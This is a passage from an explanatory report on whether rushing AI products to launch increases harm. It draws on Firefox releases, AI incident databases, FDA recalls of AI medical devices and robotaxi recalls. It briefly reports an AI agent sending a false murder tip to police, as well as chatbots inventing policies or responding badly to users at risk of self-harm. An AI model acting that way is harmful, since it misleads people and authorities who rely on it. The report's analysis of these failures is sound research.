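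Other studies complicate this mixed result. Mantyla (2013), in *On Rapid Releases and Software Testing*, notes that researchers disagree about whether rapid releases speed up bug fixing, and that even where developers fixed bugs faster, they fixed a smaller share of them. Fixed bugs also don't always reach users sooner under rapid releases. da Costa, McIntosh and colleagues (2016), in *The Impact of Switching to a Rapid Release Cycle*, found that Firefox's traditional releases prioritised a backlog of older problems, while its rapid releases prioritised problems developers had dealt with in the current cycle.

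The comparison is also weaker than the holiday study because it covers one product before and after a single change, and anything else that changed at Mozilla around the same time could have affected the results. There may have been a small increase in bugs that was not statistically significant. Still, the Firefox data suggest that a team can shorten its release cycle a great deal without an obvious collapse in quality.

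Part of the explanation is that a company can release more often without testing each version for less time. If it always has two versions in testing, it can test each one for twelve weeks and still release every six. Firefox worked roughly this way, with new code passing through a series of test versions before it reached the general public.

The amount of change in each release also matters. Six weeks of work contains fewer changes than a year of work, so engineers have less to check and fewer possible causes to investigate when something breaks. After its first rapid release, Mozilla argued that small, frequent releases improve quality. The company was praising its own decision, but the claim could be true, because engineers have less reason to push in an unfinished feature when the next release is six weeks away instead of a year.

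Firefox's schedule was as strict as those of the drug reviewers and the biologists, with a release every six weeks, but its developers could leave an unfinished feature out of a release. The reviewers and biologists had no such option. The FDA risked losing money for its staff if it missed its deadlines, and a slow laboratory risked losing credit for its work. A deadline seems most likely to reduce checking when the whole product has to be ready by then and there is a penalty for being late.

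### Which of these an AI launch resembles

Routine chatbot updates have much in common with Firefox releases. The developer runs the model on its own servers, so it can give a new version to a small share of users, compare the results with the old version's, and switch back within hours if something is wrong. It can also reuse most of its tests. OpenAI's case for iterative deployment is strongest for these updates.

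But even a modest update to a model is less contained than a software patch. When an engineer changes a few lines of code, colleagues can often find and test the functions that depend on them. Further training can change numbers throughout a model, so an update that improves its answers on tax law might make it worse at something nobody thought to check. Model faults are also harder to notice. Users notice when a browser crashes, but the Air Canada customer who got bad advice from a chatbot had no reason to doubt it at the time.

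Going back to the old version also doesn't undo what the new one has already done. Anthropic could restrict the agent that sent a false murder tip, but the police already had the tip. Some developers let anyone download a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Those developers can't withdraw a version once it has been downloaded, because users keep their copies.

The launch of a major new model looks more like a race to publish a protein structure. Rivals are working on similar products, mostly in secret, and the most valuable projects attract the most competition. If Hill and Stein's model applies, developers will be most tempted to cut checks on their most important AI models. As at the FDA, the work that comes last is probably the easiest to rush. For an AI developer, that includes the final safeguards. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, the UK's AI Security Institute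 had been unable to verify that model's final safeguards.

Some AI products resemble drugs even more closely, because their harms can go unnoticed for a long time. A patient whose tumour an AI system missed on a scan may not find out for years, and may never learn that software was involved. A bank that uses AI to decide on loans could turn down thousands of good applicants before anyone spots a pattern. The ability to update software quickly is of little use until someone notices the problem.

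The drug data also give a rough idea of how large the effect of rushing might be. In one pair of numbers from the invented table of 400 launches, rushed launches failed four times as often as careful ones. Drugs approved in December had only about a fifth more reported harm than other drugs. If 5% of careful AI launches ended in a serious failure, a fifth more would be 6%. An analyst would need roughly 8,000 launches of each kind to have a good chance of detecting that difference, and the AI industry has far fewer on record.

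Rushing could easily matter more for AI than it did for drugs, though. By the time a regulator reviews a drug, its maker has usually spent five to ten years testing it on people, so a hasty review weakens only the last of several checks. Many AI products have no equivalent trials, so the tests a developer cuts before launch may be most of the checking they would have had.

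## What AI incident databases can and cannot show

Cohen and colleagues could compare drugs approved in different months because regulators collect reports of suspected harm. The nearest equivalent for AI is the incident database, a public collection of events in which an AI system harmed someone or nearly did. Researchers commonly cite three. If rushed AI products cause more recorded harm than careful ones, these databases should contain some evidence of it, but nobody designed them to compare launches.

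### Three databases and their counts

The AI Incident Database (AIID) dates from 2020. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) describes a design inspired partly by the accident records that helped make flying safer. A manager planning a video service for children, for example, could look up what had gone wrong with earlier ones. Contributors send in reports, mostly news articles, and human editors check whether each one describes an incident, defined as "an alleged harm or near harm event" that involves an AI system. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 123 named contributors supplied 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions.

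The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs an automated AI incident monitor. Software collects clusters of news articles in several languages, and language models sort them into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and unrelated stories. The software processes four days of news at a time, so it may count an article published a week after other coverage of the same event as a second incident. The monitor also includes some general stories about trends.

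The third database, AIAAIC, covers "AI, algorithmic and automation incidents and controversies" and, like AIID, relies on manual review. Its definition of an incident, quoted in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025), requires "a sudden known or unknown event" that becomes public and causes a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis, so it excludes failures that stay secret.

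Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the most widely used counts. AIID recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024. Until 2022, it had recorded fewer than 100 a year. The OECD monitor peaked at 435 incidents in January 2026, when its six-month average was 326. That one month exceeded AIID's total for all of 2025, which shows how much the count depends on the method. Mengesha and colleagues report that by about mid-2026, AIID held 1,460 incidents and the OECD monitor held 9,218, plus 5,312 hazards. None of these figures is final, because editors keep adding incidents to past years.

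Many of the entries have little to do with faulty products. Stanford HAI's examples from 2025 include fraudsters who used deepfake videos to pose as the Chinese actor Jin Dong, and others who copied the website of a bankrupt fabric retailer. Li and colleagues reviewed 499 incidents involving generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio or video) and found that most arose from how people used the system, often maliciously. More testing might have persuaded developers to add safeguards against some of these uses. But in many cases the tool worked as its developer intended, so the number of recorded incidents can rise without products getting worse.

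### What drops out on the way

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a failure must pass before it appears in a database: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope. Suppose a bank's credit-scoring model marks down people from certain postcodes. Each applicant sees only one refusal, so nobody may detect the pattern. An applicant who does suspect something may attribute the refusal to a low income or an unfriendly clerk rather than to AI. Somebody then has to make a record that survives, but the bank may replace the model and delete its logs. The record must also reach someone who will disclose it, and the bank has a strong incentive not to. If a local newspaper runs the story, AIID's contributors will capture it only if they come across it, which is less likely if it isn't in English. Finally, the case must fall within the database's scope, and a harm that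 built up over five years has no sudden event for AIAAIC to record.

When a chatbot swears at a customer, the incident can pass all six filters in an afternoon. The customer posts a screenshot showing the company's name, journalists report it, and the company apologises.

Differences at each filter compound. Suppose, using invented numbers, that failures like the chatbot's have a 90% chance of passing each of the six filters and failures like the bank's have a 50% chance. Then 53% (0.9⁶) of failures like the chatbot's would reach the database, compared with 1.6% (0.5⁶) of those like the bank's. If both kinds were equally common, the database would hold about 34 failures like the chatbot's for every one like the bank's.

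Incident databases are most likely to miss failures that are slow and spread over many people, or that happen to people with little money and no access to English-language media. They also tend to miss failures inside companies. New laws will fill only some of this gap. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems to the authorities, but does not require anyone to pool or publish the reports. California's law covers only a handful of frontier developers and does not require publication either.

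This selection can bias the evidence on haste in either direction. Faults that develop slowly are the hardest to find in short tests, and the harm they do is the least likely to be recorded in the databases, so some of the damage from rushing is probably missing. But journalists may look harder for mistakes in a launch they already believe was rushed, which would raise the number of recorded failures even if rushing caused no more of them.

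### Incidents per use

The number of recorded incidents is the product of three things:

recorded incidents = uses × harms per use × share of harms recorded

AIID's count rose by 55% from 2024 to 2025, but harms per use could have risen or fallen. If AI use doubled in that time and the share of harms recorded stayed the same, harms per use fell by about 22%. With the same doubling in use, harms per use rose by 55% if journalists lost interest and the share recorded halved.

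A survey avoids some of these filters because companies report incidents directly. In one that Stanford HAI ran with the consultancy McKinsey, the share of organisations reporting AI incidents was 8% in both 2024 and 2025, but among those with incidents, the proportion that had three to five rose from 30% to 50%. The survey doesn't adjust for how much companies use AI either, and companies may not disclose every incident.

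Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate growth in chatbot use from changes in the risk per conversation. They studied how often chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm when US users sought support. Matching entries in the OECD monitor rose from eight in 2024 to 77 in 2025, but after the researchers removed duplicates and general stories, only one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. They then estimated the real numbers from user statistics and OpenAI's published data on its own models. By their estimate, conversations of this kind tripled from about 4 million to 12 million, while those with a bad response rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, so the share with a bad response fell from 60% to 33%.

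These estimates are rough. They assume that every chatbot behaves like ChatGPT, and the figures on bad responses come from OpenAI's results on deliberately challenging conversations. After allowing for error, the researchers estimated only a 59% chance that use had risen and harm per use had fallen. Still, the example shows that entries can rise sharply while a product gets safer.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) attempts the same division for frontier AI as a whole. It seeks an equivalent of road deaths per mile driven, so that insurers could see whether the technology was becoming more reliable. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in showing that AI is insurable, did the analysis.

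The company built two indices, each starting at 1 in 2023. The incident index averages four series: AIID's incidents involving generative or frontier AI, lawsuits over such systems, and two sets of figures that OpenAI and Anthropic publish on matters such as harmful content and banned accounts. The usage index combines the number of ChatGPT and Google Gemini users, the number of ChatGPT messages, the amount of text and other data that models process, and business spending on access to models. Business spending counts twice to offset the consumer figures. By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26. The ratio of incidents to usage therefore fell from 1 to 0.196 (3.77/19.26), a drop of just over 80% in two years.

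The direction of this result is fairly robust. When the company left out one or two series at a time, the ratio still fell in 44 of 45 versions. The exception left out both AIID and the lawsuits, so it used only the developers' own figures, which are largely missing for 2023.

The size of the fall is much less certain because it depends on the measure of use. The ratio of AIID's incidents to business spending alone fell to 8.7% of its 2023 level. But the ratio of OpenAI's content-moderation figures to ChatGPT messages, the only comparison within a single company, fell only to 87.5% of its 2024 level in one year. Measures of computing are also a poor guide to how much people use AI, because newer models may process far more text to produce a slightly better answer, and Google's total includes AI that runs with every search.

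Trout and colleagues also acknowledge weaknesses in their incident index, which has only three annual data points. More public interest in AI leads to more reports, while failures that have become routine attract fewer. They suspect that the second effect is much larger, in which case the true rate of incidents per use fell by less than the index suggests. They also argue that their estimate of the decline is conservative because the developers' figures include harms that the developers prevented. That is true only if prevented harms are a growing share of the total, since the index starts at 1 and a constant exaggeration would cancel out. Their share has plausibly grown, because companies have been investing in detection, but the published figures don't separate prevented harms from those that occurred.

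Even an accurate rate of incidents per use would be little help in judging the effect of haste. Models improved between 2023 and 2025, and users learned which tasks they could trust them with. A model rushed to release in 2025 could easily be safer per use than one released carefully in 2023 and still be less safe than it would have been after another month of testing.

The ratio also counts a trivial incident and a disaster equally. Trout and colleagues think the worst losses are growing even as incidents per use fall. Their examples range from the refund policy that Air Canada's chatbot invented in 2022 to a 2025 lawsuit alleging that false claims by Google's AI search cost a Minnesota solar company tens of millions of dollars in contracts. A few famous cases can't establish a trend. But if most of the cost of AI failures comes from a few very large ones, a developer should care more about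 the size of the worst incident than about the average rate.

### What happens after an incident

The last link in the chain is the cost to the developer. The databases contain some information about consequences. For *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) had a language model read one news article for each of 9,705 entries from AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD monitor. The model listed the reported responses to each incident, by anyone, and then sorted them into categories. The table gives the lowest and highest shares among the three databases. An entry can count in several rows.

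| Reported response | Share of classified entries |
|---|---|
| Legal or regulatory action | 33.5–44.6% |
| Restricting or withdrawing the system | 19.5–25.2% |
| Financial or commercial measures, such as compensation | 12.6–15.8% |
| Denial or avoidance | 3.3–4.4% |

Legal or regulatory action appears in more than a third of the 6,893 entries that the model classified. Nearly all of those entries had a reported response, so this share probably overstates how often a product's failure leads to legal trouble for its developer. As a share of all 9,705 entries, legal or regulatory action falls to somewhere between 24% and 32%. The right figure is probably between the two estimates, because some of the excluded articles did not describe an AI incident.

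Popchanovska and colleagues acknowledge that news coverage also inflates the legal and financial shares, because journalists are more likely to report a lawsuit than a quiet software fix. But their method could miss legal action. They used only the first article linked to each entry, and an article from the week of the incident can't mention a lawsuit filed a year later.

More importantly, the study doesn't record how much a response cost or whether it happened. It counts a promise to compensate customers the same way as a payment, and it counts payments equally whatever their size. The tribunal in the Air Canada case ordered the airline to pay only about C$812. The party that pays also doesn't have to be the developer. In one New York case, a judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. That fine counts as a legal response to an AI incident,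 even though OpenAI paid nothing.

*RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025) focused on harm to the companies that deploy AI. It reviewed more than 700 incidents from AIID and other sources and kept 68 well-documented conversations with chatbots and similar systems. It assigned each case one main type of harm, which was damage to reputation in almost 90% of cases, legal liability in just over 10%, and financial loss in only two cases. About a fifth of the reputational cases (roughly 12 of all 68 cases) were severe, and in many of these the company took its system offline.

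This is weaker evidence that failures damage companies' reputations than it seems, because the method made such a result very likely. Le Jeune and colleagues chose cases that could harm the deployer and found them in public sources, so nearly all involved some bad publicity. Their severity scale also depends partly on publicity. A case can count as severe because major international media covered it, and it counts as low severity if it had no immediate effect on the company's business or reputation. A company could therefore appear under "reputation damage" without losing any customers.

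The companies' responses are probably more informative. In 69% of the cases they made no operational change, in 19% they patched the system, and in 12% they shut it down. Some may have made repairs without telling anyone, but if most of these failures had been expensive, we would expect visible changes in more than 31% of cases. Finding out how much money was at stake requires other data, such as the company filings that some researchers have matched to incidents.

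### Coding incidents for haste

None of the published descriptions of the three databases mentions a field for testing time or release pressure. When AIID began, its basic fields were the title, source, author, submitter, incident number, and the dates of the report and the incident. Popchanovska and colleagues list much more detailed fields for the other two. The OECD monitor's fields cover the harm, the economic setting, the type of model and the response, while AIAAIC's include the developer, the system's purpose, the ethical issues and the consequences. Researchers can use these fields to count incidents involving chatbots or banks, but not incidents that followed shortened testing.

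Outside groups could add the missing field, because McGregor designed AIID to let them attach their own classifications to its incidents. Li and colleagues have shown how to classify causes by hand. Two of them used a list that grew to 14 kinds of failure, such as invented facts and weak safeguards. They practised on a tenth of the incidents, each coded the rest separately, and then discussed every disagreement until they agreed.

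A team studying haste could follow the same procedure, recording for each incident how long the developer tested the product, how much testing its earlier practice or a stated standard required, and whether a fixed date or a rival's launch determined the timing. To avoid outcome bias, the coders should work only from documents written before the failure and ideally not know which launches failed.

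Classifying only the incidents would show what kinds of fault tend to follow a rushed launch. If most faults in rushed products were weak safeguards, while most in carefully launched ones were false statements, developers would know which tests were most important to keep. But, like any list of failures, the results would not show whether rushing makes failure more likely.

To estimate whether rushed launches fail more often, researchers would also need data on launches without a recorded incident. Epidemiologists use this design, called a case-control study, when a disease is too rare to wait for new cases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 of 100 failed launches were rushed, compared with 25 of 100 similar launches that had no recorded incident. The odds that a launch was rushed are 40/60 in the first group and 25/75 in the second, so the odds ratio is 2. If failures are rare, rushed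 launches therefore fail about twice as often. Some launches in the second group would have failed without anyone recording it, but statisticians can sometimes put limits on how much this kind of selection distorts the result.

It is harder to find out how long a developer tested its system. In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Adolf Hitler shortly after an update that relaxed its safety filters. xAI removed the posts and temporarily suspended Grok's text replies. Stanford HAI reports that critics blamed the decision to weaken the filters. If they are right, the cause was a bad design choice, which may not have been rushed. To judge whether it was, a researcher would need to know how long xAI tested that update and how long it usually tests updates. Developers and news articles seldom give these figures, so most incidents would have to be recorded as "unknown".

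## Recalls of AI medical devices and automated vehicles

Incident databases contain AI products that failed and almost none that worked. Recall records are better evidence because a regulator that registers recalls usually also keeps a list of the products on sale. The FDA, for instance, publishes a list of the AI-enabled medical devices it has authorised, and anyone can look up each one in its recall database. Researchers can therefore count the devices without a recall as well as those with one, and work out what share of each kind of device failed.

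A recall also has a legal definition, so recall records depend less on what journalists choose to cover. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) quotes the federal rule, which covers only products that the FDA considers to violate the laws it enforces. But nearly all recalls are voluntary, and a company can withdraw a troubled product from the market without a recall. Bayer did this with Essure, a permanent contraceptive implant that had raised major safety concerns. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) uses the case to warn that recall counts probably understate the harm.

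### The 510(k) route

The FDA reviews medical devices most strictly when they could do the most harm. The maker of a high-risk device, such as a pacemaker, needs premarket approval and must show in a clinical trial that the device is safe and effective. The maker of a low- or moderate-risk device can usually take the 510(k) route, which requires showing only that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, known as the predicate. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) examined 691 AI devices and found that 668 had come through this route.

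According to the FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process*, a 510(k) application may include clinical data "as appropriate". The company may run a prospective study, in which doctors try the device on new patients and researchers record what happens, or a retrospective study, for example by testing its software on stored scans with known diagnoses. It may also do no clinical testing. Of the 691 public summaries that Lin and colleagues read, six reported a randomised trial and three reported what happened to patients.

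The predicate may have had no clinical testing either, and it may contain no AI. A University of Minnesota research summary describes a study of more than 35,000 devices cleared through the 510(k) route. A device's own risk of recall was about 81% higher if its maker had cited at least three predicates whose recalls were still open. This may be because faults pass from one generation of a product to the next, or because some kinds of device are more prone to faults.

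The FDA defends the route by pointing out that the average application now runs to more than 1,000 pages, and that fewer than 2% of these devices have a recall in the two more serious classes in any year. The agency also argues that unnecessary scrutiny would delay patients' access to useful devices.

### Recalls and missing clinical studies

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, August 2025) compared the recall records of 950 AI devices with what their makers had reported about clinical testing. Sixty devices (6.3%) had at least one recall, with 182 recall events in total. Companies had not resolved 108 of these events by November 2024, including 20 that were more than three years old.

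Of the 182 recall events, 43.4% came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate that earlier research found for all 510(k) devices. Part of this difference may be because many AI devices are new. A device cleared in 2023, for example, could have had only an early recall by the time Lee and colleagues looked. But recalls were still concentrated in the first year after they adjusted for time on the market. An estimated 3.4% of devices had a first recall within one year and 8.2% within five, or about 1.2% a year after the first. This is what we would expect if some faults reach the market that more testing could have caught.

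Devices without reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Lee and colleagues adjusted this result for the type of manufacturer, the medical specialty and whether the FDA had cleared the device before 2020. If a hypothetical 4% of devices with reported validation had a recall, 2.8 times the odds would mean that about 10.4% of devices without reported validation had one.

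A second team, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), got a weaker result from much the same products. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* covers 903 devices, 43 of which had been recalled by August 2024.

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Devices with a recall |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

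Ren and colleagues then estimated hazard ratios, which compare how quickly recalls occur among devices that haven't had one yet and so account for how long each device has been on sale. After adjustment, devices with missing information about clinical studies had a hazard ratio of 1.39, with a 95% interval of 0.84 to 3.52. The interval includes 1, which would mean no difference. The researchers still report a higher risk because they had decided in advance to accept any factor with at least an 80% probability of raising it. For a typical device with no reported problems, the modeled chance of a recall within a year is 3.7% with a clinical study, 4.9% without one and 5.4% if the information is missing.

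### Why the two estimates differ

Before any adjustment, the two studies nearly agree. In the last two rows of the table combined, 30 of the 398 devices without a reported study had a recall, compared with 13 of the 505 devices with one. The odds ratio is (30/368) ÷ (13/492), or about 3.1, which is close to Lee and colleagues' 2.8. The switch from odds to hazards doesn't explain much of the difference, because odds ratios and hazard ratios are similar when recalls are rare. Most of it must come from the adjustments.

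Hardware is the most obvious confounder. In Ren and colleagues' data, 12.1% of devices that combine software with hardware had a recall, compared with 2.1% of software sold on its own. Ren and colleagues adjusted for this difference, but Lee and colleagues did not. If the makers of scanners and monitors publish clinical studies less often than software companies do, the figure of 2.8 includes some recall risk that comes from the hardware.

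But Ren and colleagues may have adjusted for too much. Their model also adjusts for problems that users and manufacturers reported after release. Suppose a company skips a clinical study, misses a fault, receives complaints and then recalls the device. The complaints are part of how the missing study led to the recall, so holding them constant hides part of the effect the model is supposed to measure. The team's statistical method also assumes from the start that most of its 30 or more factors matter little, and 43 recalled devices were too few to move the estimates very far from that assumption.

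The true ratio may therefore be between 1.39 and 2.8, and both studies are compatible with a ratio of 2. Neither can show that running a clinical study would have prevented a recall, because companies that pay for studies may also have better engineers.

Simple comparisons of recall rates can be badly misleading. Dubin and colleagues followed 28,556 other medical devices and found that those with premarket approval, which requires trials, were recalled at 2.74 times the rate of 510(k) devices, and at 7.30 times the rate for the most serious class of recall. This is because the FDA requires trials for devices that are already dangerous and watches them more closely afterwards, not because the trials made them dangerous.

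Testing before release misses many faults, even when devices go through trials. *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* (Craven, 2026) reports on 193 high-risk devices, more than a third of which had a serious recall. The typical recall came 2.6 years after approval, whereas the main trials had typically followed patients for six to nine months. Most features of the devices and their trials did not predict recalls, but trial design predicted the most serious ones. Of the devices tested in a single group of patients with no comparison group, 33.3% had a recall of the most serious class, compared with 6.3% of those whose trials compared groups of patients treated over the same period. This gives some support to the idea that better testing catches more faults, though different kinds of devices may also have been tested in different kinds of trials.

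### Investor pressure and its rivals

Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies as for other devices (95% interval 2.4 to 14.6). Public companies made 53.2% of the devices but had 91.8% of the recall events. Both percentages describe public companies, although the news site Healthcare Brew reported them as a comparison between public and private companies.

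Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch faster, and they call for more research. One of them, Tinglong Dai of Johns Hopkins University, told Healthcare Brew that investors want to see new AI devices every year and that "the pressure itself might have contributed to the recalls". If that is right, it would be evidence that commercial pressure leads to faults, the first link in the chain. But the study did not measure investor pressure or how quickly companies launched their devices, and there are at least three other explanations.

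One possible explanation is sales. Public companies accounted for 98.7% of the recalled units, so their devices were probably in far wider use. If a fault affects one unit in every 1,000, a company with 50 units in hospitals has about a 5% chance of seeing it, while a company with 2,000 units has an 86% chance, even if their products are equally good. Dubin and colleagues warn that heavier use makes problems easier to find and is hard to adjust for, and Lee and colleagues did not adjust for it. Sales would have to be strongly linked to both stock-market listing and recalls to explain a ratio as large as 5.9, but both links are plausible.

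Another factor is the kind of product. Large listed companies make many of the scanners and other big machines on the FDA's list. Some of the 113 recalls of AI devices that Lin and colleagues describe had nothing to do with AI. The reasons included a probe handle that might crack, a lock that prevented scanning, and lubricating grease that left marks on images of the head. A single device accounts for 27 of the 113. Chen and colleagues found software causes behind 46% of recalls of AI devices, compared with 9% for 510(k) devices in general, so software is a major cause but far from the only one.

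Third, a listed company is more likely to have a department that tracks complaints and files recalls promptly, while a start-up may quietly fix its software without calling the change a recall. *Is Public Equity Deadly* (2021), a post on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance about safety in coal mines, notes that listed companies have stricter disclosure rules and more reputation to lose. Those differences could make listed companies safer or make their failures more visible.

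Research on recall timing further complicates the investor-pressure theory. *Short Termism, Bad News Disclosure and Public Health* found that drug companies under greater short-term pressure from the stock market took significantly longer to recall drugs, even compared with companies working on the same drug. *CEO Stock Ownership, Recall Timing, and Stock Market Penalties* found that companies whose chief executives own more of the stock recall medical devices more slowly. Investor pressure might therefore cause more faults but also delay the recalls that reveal them, and we wouldn't expect that delay to produce an excess of early recalls.

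Lee and colleagues also found that 40% of recalled devices from private companies lacked validation, compared with 77.7% from established public companies and 96.9% from smaller public ones. This fits their theory, but the data cover only recalled devices, so they don't show how often each kind of company validates its products in general. A better test would use sales figures for each device to compare recalls per unit sold at the same companies before and after they went public. A rise after listing would be much stronger evidence that investor pressure contributes to recalls.

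### Thin validation is not haste

Both studies measure limited validation. A device counts as unvalidated if its public summary reports no clinical study, however long the company spent developing it. A missing report doesn't prove that nobody ran a study. Dai told MedTech Dive that a clinical study is "not required, and so people don't do it", so companies can skip one and still meet the official standard. Some of the unvalidated devices were no doubt rushed to market, but neither dataset shows which ones.

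Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* describes a lawsuit over the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. Its seller, Acclarent, added AI to the system in 2021. A patient who had a stroke after an operation alleges that Acclarent "lowered its safety standards to rush the new technology to market" and aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of it. Acclarent denies the allegations, and its owner says no credible evidence links the AI to any injury.

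The FDA received eight reports of malfunctions or injuries in about three years before the AI was introduced, and at least 100 afterwards. Nobody has published the number of operations in each period, so it's unclear whether the rate of reports rose. The FDA also cautions that such reports can't establish what caused an accident. A court with access to the company's internal documents could learn more from this one case about whether the AI was rushed than from the recall data for 950 devices.

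Cuts at the FDA may eventually provide better evidence on the effects of rushed review. Reuters reports that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in a key FDA unit left in early 2025, and that the workload of some reviewers nearly doubled. Because the cuts had nothing to do with the quality of any product, researchers could compare devices cleared before and after them, much as Cohen and colleagues compared drugs approved before holidays with other drugs. This would work only if the mix of devices did not change too much.

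### Four automated-driving programmes

Automated vehicles are the other AI products with a proper recall system. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, publishes each recall filing with the number of vehicles affected. The companies also expanded at different speeds, so people often compare them to judge whether rushing is worthwhile.

Uber's programme ended first. In March 2018, one of its test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, found that the immediate cause was the operator's failure to watch the road while looking at a phone. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators and an inadequate safety culture. Some months earlier, Uber had cut the crew of each test car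 from two people to one, a rare documented case of a company reducing its checks. But the car was on a test run with no customer on board, so it was not strictly a rushed deployment.

The cost of the death to Uber is hard to separate from the effects of other events. Uber stopped testing on public roads for about nine months and settled with members of Herzberg's family for an undisclosed sum. Prosecutors charged the operator but not the company. A year after the death, investors still valued the self-driving unit at $7.25 billion. Uber gave up the unit only in December 2020, after the pandemic had cut demand for rides, in a deal with Aurora that valued it at about $4 billion. Uber also invested $400 million in Aurora.

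Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company, expanded quickly in 2023 and planned to add several cities to its service. That October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, partly because it concluded that the company had withheld information about the dragging. Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars.

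Cruise paid about $2.1 million in official penalties, a tiny amount compared with what followed. It paid $1.5 million to NHTSA, $500,000 to settle a federal criminal case over a false report, and $112,500 to another California regulator. In December 2024 GM stopped funding the taxi service, on which it had spent more than $10 billion since 2016. Most of that was the cost of building the service, not of the accident. GM cited the time and money needed to expand and the growing competition. Cruise might have survived the crash if it had been open about it from the start, in which case much of the loss resulted from concealment rather than haste.

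Tesla deployed the fastest of the four, measured by number of vehicles. It sells driver-assistance software that ordinary customers must supervise, and it gave hundreds of thousands of them a version it called a beta. In February 2023 it recalled about 363,000 cars because the beta could make them break traffic laws at junctions. In December 2023 it recalled about two million because its Autopilot system did too little to keep drivers attentive. NHTSA later identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which misuse of Autopilot appeared to play a part, and opened an inquiry into whether the December recall had solved the problem.

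In August 2025 a Miami jury found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal crash in 2019. Tesla's share of the damages was about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages, and the company said it would appeal. It has not disclosed what its recalls cost, but it carried them out through remote software updates, which are far cheaper than workshop repairs. Tesla went on selling the product in the meantime, and of the four companies it is the best example of one that moved fast and kept going.

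Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, is the usual example of patient deployment. It began as a Google project in 2009 and did not offer the general public rides without a human driver until 2020. It has still had many recalls.

| Filed | Fault | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Misjudging the path of a vehicle under tow | 444 |
| June 2024 | Hitting a utility pole | 672 |
| May 2025 | Hitting chains, gates and similar barriers | 1,212 |
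| December 2025 | Passing stopped school buses | 3,067 |
| June 2026 | Entering closed freeway construction zones | almost 4,000 |
| November 2026 | Entering closed freeway lanes; not staying stopped for police hand signals (two recalls) | 4,488 |

The last column is a poor guide to how serious each fault was, because a company's cars usually run the same software and a fault in it leads to a recall of most or all of the fleet. The figures better show how fleets have grown. Waymo's recalls covered about ten times as many cars in November 2026 as in February 2024, so it is no longer clear that the company belongs at the slow end of the comparison.

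Waymo's software fixes also worked less well than it had hoped. By late November 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 cases of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses, according to *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from an NHTSA official. Waymo had updated its software on 17 November and believed that its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers do. But Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the district told NHTSA of five more incidents that month, after Waymo said it had updated its software to fix the problem. The recall that followed covered 3,067 vehicles, according to CarScoops.

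The freeway faults followed a similar course. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. By June 2026, several of its cars had driven into closed construction zones in San Francisco and Phoenix (ABC7 Los Angeles, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch*, 2026). The company recalled its fleet but kept operating. Five months later, it had to file another recall for a closely related fault. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that this recall and another concerning police hand signals each covered all 4,488 vehicles.

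Days before those filings, the California DMV had barred Waymo from the state's freeways and called its cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that three cars had entered construction zones near Burlingame and that another had tried to get past a police car that was slowing traffic. Waymo said it knew of no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane fault. It has not disclosed any of these costs. The software updates were probably cheap, but losing access to California's freeways makes longer trips slower and the service less attractive.

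### Crash rates per mile

The four programmes can't be ranked by recall counts, because Tesla's cars drive far more miles than Waymo's. Crash rates account for miles driven, but the companies calculate them differently.

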